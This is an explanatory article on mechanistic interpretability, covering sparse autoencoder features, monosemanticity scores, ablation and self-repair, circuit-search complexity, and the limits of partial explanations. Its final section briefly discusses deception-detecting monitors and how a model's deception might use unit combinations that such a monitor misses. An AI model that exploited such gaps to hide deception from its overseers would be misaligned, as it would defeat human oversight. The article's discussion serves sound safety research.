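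"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that there is an ideal set of features, many of which have similar directions, and that a small autoencoder covers each group of similar features with one broad feature. A larger autoencoder may instead split features because it has room to, as when "red" and "circle" became three kinds of object. In either case, the number of features depends partly on the size the researcher chooses, so it can't by itself show that the network has too few units.

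Autoencoders that perform equally well can also learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, and cites work in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features. Some features are more stable, such as the Arabic feature, which had a close match in a second language model.

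### Measuring how many roles a feature has

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared autoencoder features with the activations they were trained to reconstruct, using Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They found the 80 most active units for each concept in a dataset. When the concepts were four parts of speech, all four shared about 38% of these units in Gemma, compared with about 18% in an autoencoder with about 16,000 features.

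They then measured how well a unit's activation separates the concepts. The score is 0 if the unit's activations are distributed identically for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

| Dataset | Gemma's own units | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

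The features scored higher on every dataset, but a high score doesn't require a single role. Suppose a unit's activation is always about 1 for world news, 2 for sport, 3 for business and 4 for science. It would have a perfect score even though it responds to all four. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, since they count a unit as monosemantic if its activations for different concepts are clearly separate. They also give the maximum score to any unit that is active for only one concept in the data. This raises the average for features that are rarely active, even if other concepts might activate them on other text.

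In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) likewise found a large improvement on a benchmark based on a user study. Sparsity and the number of features influenced the result most.

Interventions give a more direct test of a feature's role. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept from the models while leaving the others intact. When they weakened activations according to how typical each value was of the concept, the autoencoder gave better results than the original units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the relevant features off completely, it gave better results in only 19 of 40. If each feature had served just one concept, switching it off should have given a clearer advantage. As with the autoencoders in Claude, the original units were numbers in the model's hidden state, so the comparison doesn't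 show that autoencoders improve on MLP units, which are the subject of most of this dispute.

Some features still appear to be mixed, such as those Ait Hou and Hwa found that blend word senses. Starting from such findings, Claflin (2026) proposes in *Feature Integration Spaces* that networks represent combinations of features as well as the features themselves. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". A unit that responds to both words in a pair may be computing what they mean together. This resembles the earlier idea that some tasks require mixed units.

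Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of similar size did. What the autoencoder missed was therefore not just unimportant noise. Claflin then added a component that receives the features and predicts the missing part. It has a linear part and a part that multiplies pairs of features. For two features with strengths f₁ and f₂, the second part is

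½((v₁f₁ + v₂f₂)² − (v₁f₁)² − (v₂f₂)²) = v₁v₂f₁f₂

where v₁ and v₂ are learned weights. The result is zero unless both features are active. Training everything together reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162.

Most of this improvement came from the linear part, which alone reduced the disturbance to the model's predictions by 50.9%. With the multiplicative part included, the reduction was 51.9%. Claflin notes that a much larger ordinary autoencoder might learn some of what the linear part captured. The results show that the original autoencoder left out something important, but they are weak evidence that combinations explain why features remain mixed.

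### Telling a component from an artefact

A direction can have a clear description without being something the network uses. Several tests can help to tell the difference:

| Test | Result if the network uses the direction | Result if it is an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Train another autoencoder | A similar direction appears | The direction often changes |
| Randomise the network's weights | A learned feature disappears | A similar feature may remain |
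| Try a different kind of input | The description still fits | The description may fail |
| Change the feature's strength | The output changes as the description predicts | The output changes little or in unrelated ways |
| Trace the later units | Some of them read the direction as one thing | They read its parts separately |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well on the third test. It was active for pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues had trained the autoencoder only on text. A comment on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* recommends the fourth test for distinguishing features of the model from features of the data. Bricken and colleagues ran this test on the Arabic feature, and removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script.

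No single test is enough to show that a different set of components restores single roles. A network may use features for single tokens that would also appear with random weights. Changing the strength of a "red circle" direction would predictably affect both colour and shape, even if the network represented them separately.

The last test can distinguish the two cases that an autoencoder cannot. If colour and shape have one unit each, a later unit that detects red can give h₁ a weight of 1 and h₂ a weight of 0. If three features share the two units, a later unit that detects x₁ has to subtract h₂, or it will also respond to x₃. Cammarata ran a test of this kind, searching without success for later units that detect the car among InceptionV1's dog units.

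## What stands between readable units and an explanation of the whole network

Even if researchers had a correct short description of every unit in a network, or of every learned direction that replaces the units, they would still have to explain how these parts work together to produce the output. The four views disagree about how hard these descriptions are to write, but several obstacles to explaining the whole network remain whichever view is right.

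### From roles to interactions

The 458,752 MLP units of Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs. In about 3.3 billion, both units are in the same layer, so neither feeds the other. For the remaining 102 billion, the product w · v measures how strongly the earlier unit feeds the later one.

A gated unit has two lists of input weights, so a complete table of these connection strengths would contain about 204 billion numbers. The table would be accurate, but it would be about 25 times as large as the model itself, which has about 8 billion weights, and it would still leave out every connection that runs through attention.

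Dropping the weak connections would shorten the table, but weak connections can have a large combined effect. If 10,000 earlier units each add or subtract 0.01 at random, the later unit's sum typically changes by about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1, which can be enough to switch the unit on or off.

On the superposition view, many of these small contributions are interference that later layers have to suppress. On the view that context sets a unit's role, most of what needs explaining is how units interact. Cammarata's view makes a short list of important connections more plausible, but units with one role each could still interact in complicated ways.

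The numbers are much smaller for a single task. The subject–verb agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found has about 200 units, which form about 19,900 pairs. But a model has many skills, and their circuits may share units. Explaining each circuit separately doesn't show what happens when the model uses several of them on the same text.

### How errors accumulate

An explanation that relies on many descriptions can fail wherever any one of them is wrong. Suppose an explanation requires 50 descriptions to hold, and each holds on 95% of inputs. If their failures are independent, all 50 hold on about 8% of inputs (0.95⁵⁰).

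Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If all 50 descriptions fail on the same 5% of inputs, perhaps because nobody tested them on Bengali text, the explanation works on the other 95%. In an intermediate case, all 50 fail together on 4% of inputs, and each fails independently on 1% of the rest. The explanation then works on 0.96 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 58%, of inputs. Dependence can also make the result worse than the 8% expected from independent failures. If the failures are spread out so that, for each input, at least one description fails, the explanation never works, even though each description is right on 95% of inputs.

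The illustration also assumes that a single failure makes the explanation wrong. This is true of a chain of steps, as in the questions about state capitals, but less true when many units support the same answer. In the example of "John" and "Luke", "John" stayed ahead until six of its eight supporting units were missing. If each unit independently fails to make its expected contribution 5% of the time, six or more will fail together in fewer than one in a million cases.

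We can't work out the accuracy of a large explanation from the accuracy of its parts, because the errors in the parts may cancel out or build up. Tigges and colleagues tested their simulations on single units. Simulating a thousand units at once would show which happens.

### Rare inputs and rare combinations

A description can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. If it holds on all n randomly chosen inputs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 10,000 successes, that is up to 300 failures in a million inputs. This bound also assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the network will receive later, which is risky because BERT's units had different meanings on different datasets.

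Combinations of units, such as the pointed objects and socks in Neel Nanda's example from Hindustan Times, are harder to cover in a collection of text. If two such units are each active on one token in 100,000, independently of each other, they are active together on one token in 10 billion, so a collection of 10 billion tokens would contain about one example.

Researchers could activate pairs of units artificially instead of waiting for the right text. At 1,000 pairs per second, testing all 105 billion pairs in just one context each would take more than three years. Testing every group of three units at the same rate would take about 500,000 years.

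Nanda's worry applies even if each unit has only one role. Both units in his example have a clear role, and the harm comes from how later layers combine them, so his worry is closest to the third view. Superposition would add another problem, because networks should prefer to overlap features that rarely occur together. Interference would then be worst on unusual combinations, which tests on ordinary text are least likely to include.

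Some parts of a network may also be impossible to study. Chris Olah of Anthropic, quoted in Hyperdimensional, has suggested that much of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### When later layers compensate

Ablation is the most direct way to test a unit's role, but later layers can partly make up for what researchers remove. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

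Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed. The total effect is how much the score changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer's output also deprives later layers of information.

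In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP layers normally lowered the top answer's score, but they lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted that answer was removed. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

Ablation alone can't distinguish these two responses. Suppose that an earlier part of the network contributes 3 to a score:

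| Later part | Score with the earlier part | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Erases the contribution | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Acts as a backup | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Removing the earlier part leaves the score unchanged in both rows. In the first row, that part had no net effect on the score, but in the second it normally produced the whole score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models compensate for the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text as well. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up for the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

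Part of the repair, possibly around 30%, was a side effect of normalisation. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which lowers this number to S′ and increases all the remaining scores. With no other response from later layers, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × score − (S/S′) × direct effect

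With a score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. More than a third of the head's contribution seems to have been repaired, although no later unit or attention head compensated for its removal.

Some MLP units also contributed to the repair. In Llama-7B, the unit that compensated most in the last MLP layer made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In a smaller model, the units that compensated most differed between prompts. Many of these units had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less after the ablation.

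Such units are a problem for methods that describe a unit by the texts that activate it. McGrath and colleagues point out that these units may have no clear meaning in terms of the input, because they respond to the model's own computations. For example, a unit might be active whenever earlier layers promote some answer too strongly, whatever the text is about.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the units which seem to compensate for an ablation are following the same rule they followed before it. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP units, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

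Instead of only switching the core off, they varied its signal in steps. A dose λ of 1 leaves the core at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value it would have for the opposite statement. The contribution of a later unit to the verdict was close to a straight line:

E = own + γλ

where "own" and γ are constants for that unit and type of statement. If own is 1 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −1 in normal operation and 1 once the core's signal is gone. An observer who tested only those two doses would think that the unit had changed from opposing the verdict to supporting it. As in the earlier example with h and c, one rule covers both apparent roles.

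The researchers tested 81 later components, including MLP units and parts of attention heads. For 68 of them, the slope γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52, meaning they worked against the core, and positive for 16. Lines fitted to the responses at three doses also predicted the responses at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The size of γ was correlated with how closely the later component's input weights matched the core's output vector, so the weights alone can partly predict where compensation will appear.

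This result makes compensation look much more manageable, but it comes from one kind of task and from components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text and thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. The two studies also differ on normalisation, which accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

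Layers also counteract each other when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, compared with a typical magnitude of 0.016 for random directions.

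If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, an overlap of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger later, so the models evidently learn it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and that the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a unit's output vector can overstate how much of its contribution reaches later layers.

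Compensation is an obstacle on all four views because it affects the main method for testing them, but it harms some conclusions less than others. Rushing and Nanda note that researchers looking for a circuit only have to decide which parts are important. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation will seldom hide them, though it can cause mistakes about borderline cases.

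### The limits of searching for circuits

Even with perfect measurements, researchers have to search for the units that matter. The units of Llama-3.1-8B form 2^458,752 possible subsets, a number with about 138,000 digits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this search are intractable. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. For some versions, even approximating the answer is intractable.

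Removing units one at a time can miss the smallest circuit that supports a behaviour. Suppose a behaviour survives if unit A is working, or if units B and C are both working. A researcher who removes A first will find that the behaviour survives, but that removing either B or C then destroys it. The search ends with a circuit of B and C, although A alone would have been enough. Checking all eight subsets of the three units would reveal this, but the number of subsets doubles with each additional unit.

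These proofs concern the worst case, so trained networks may still be easier to analyse than the hardest networks one could construct, and there may be methods that usually work. Arora and colleagues found their small circuits without checking every subset, though these circuits aren't guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

Adolfi and colleagues also showed that some more modest problems are tractable. One is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it can't do without. Researchers can list the units in any order and switch off more and more of them from the start. The behaviour remains with no units off and fails with all of them off, so at some point switching off one more unit must break it. Researchers can find such a point among 458,752 units in about 19 tests by repeatedly halving the range. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary units.

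A global interpretation can also be hard to verify because it must hold for every input. Checking that a circuit works on one input takes a single run of the network, but there are 2^784, or about 10²³⁶, possible black-and-white images of 784 pixels. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so researchers need a proof that uses the structure of the network to cover them all.

If each unit had only one role, a circuit would be easier to read once someone had found it, but that alone wouldn't make the smallest circuit easy to find.

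### Why understanding might compound

A network's size can be an obstacle to explaining all of it, but Cammarata argues, in passages that thezvi quotes, that size can also help. He compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each solved part limits what the remaining parts can be. Larger models also have narrower units, which he finds easier to recognise. He concludes that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most.

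Connections between units can spread errors through an explanation, but they can also help researchers find those errors. Suppose a unit has 16 plausible descriptions, one of which is right. If each neighbouring unit that researchers already understand rules out half of the remaining wrong descriptions, five neighbours reduce the number of wrong descriptions from 15 to about 0.5 on average.

Interpreting a unit through its neighbours works only if the neighbours' descriptions are mostly right and specific enough to rule out some interpretations. A wrong description could still seem to fit several surrounding units and lead researchers to misread them. Broad labels are especially risky because they fit almost any neighbour.

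How much understanding individual units helps explain the whole network depends largely on how many other units each one strongly interacts with. If every unit in Llama-3.1-8B had 50 important partners, there would be about 11.5 million important pairs out of 105 billion possible pairs. Doubling the number of units would then double the number of important pairs but roughly quadruple the number of possible pairs.

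The answer also determines how much automation can help. AI agents already write and test descriptions of units, as in the work of Tigges and colleagues. Suppose that 1,000 agents worked at once and needed one minute per item:

| What the agents describe | Number of items | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit | 458,752 | Less than 8 hours |
| Important pairs, with 50 partners per unit | About 11.5 million | About 8 days |
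| Every pair | About 105 billion | About 200 years |

The small circuits for single tasks, and the finding that most units have one dominant mode, suggest that relatively few interactions matter on ordinary inputs. They are much weaker evidence about rare inputs. Automation also makes shared errors more likely. If the same kind of model writes and judges the descriptions, the writer and the judge may miss the same things, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

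Cammarata distinguishes the claim that understanding builds on itself from the stronger claim that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs. He calls the stronger claim highly speculative. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. They list incompleteness, scalability and robustness to adversaries among the field's open problems.

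### Goals that need less than a global account

Many uses of interpretability don't require an explanation of the whole network. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims at complete understanding, from a pragmatic one, which aims at interventions for particular safety tasks. Hyperdimensional lists several things that solved interpretability might allow, including weakening unwanted behaviour, explaining a strange output and monitoring a model while people use it. These goals need different amounts of understanding:

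| Goal | What researchers need to know | Does it need a global account? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one strange output | What the relevant units did on that input | No |
| Weaken a known behaviour | Which change reduces it, and what else the change affects in tests | No |
| Detect a known warning sign | Which activations accompany it, and how often they mislead | No |
| Rule out a behaviour on every input | What the network can do on all inputs, including rare ones | Yes, unless a narrower proof covers that behaviour |

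Researchers can reach the first three goals despite some of the obstacles above. A monitor with a known error rate can be useful even if nobody understands most of the network, and ablation can help explain one output if researchers also check for compensation. But success at these goals is weak evidence of success at the last one. A monitor built to detect one known form of deception might miss another form that uses a different combination of units.

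Cammarata gives a related reason for not aiming at such targets directly. He considers "deception" a useful starting point, but expects the behaviour to consist of smaller parts that researchers will recognise only after mapping the network around them. If he is right, a deception detector could work before anyone can explain the whole network, but its developers would struggle to tell which kinds of deception it covers. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.
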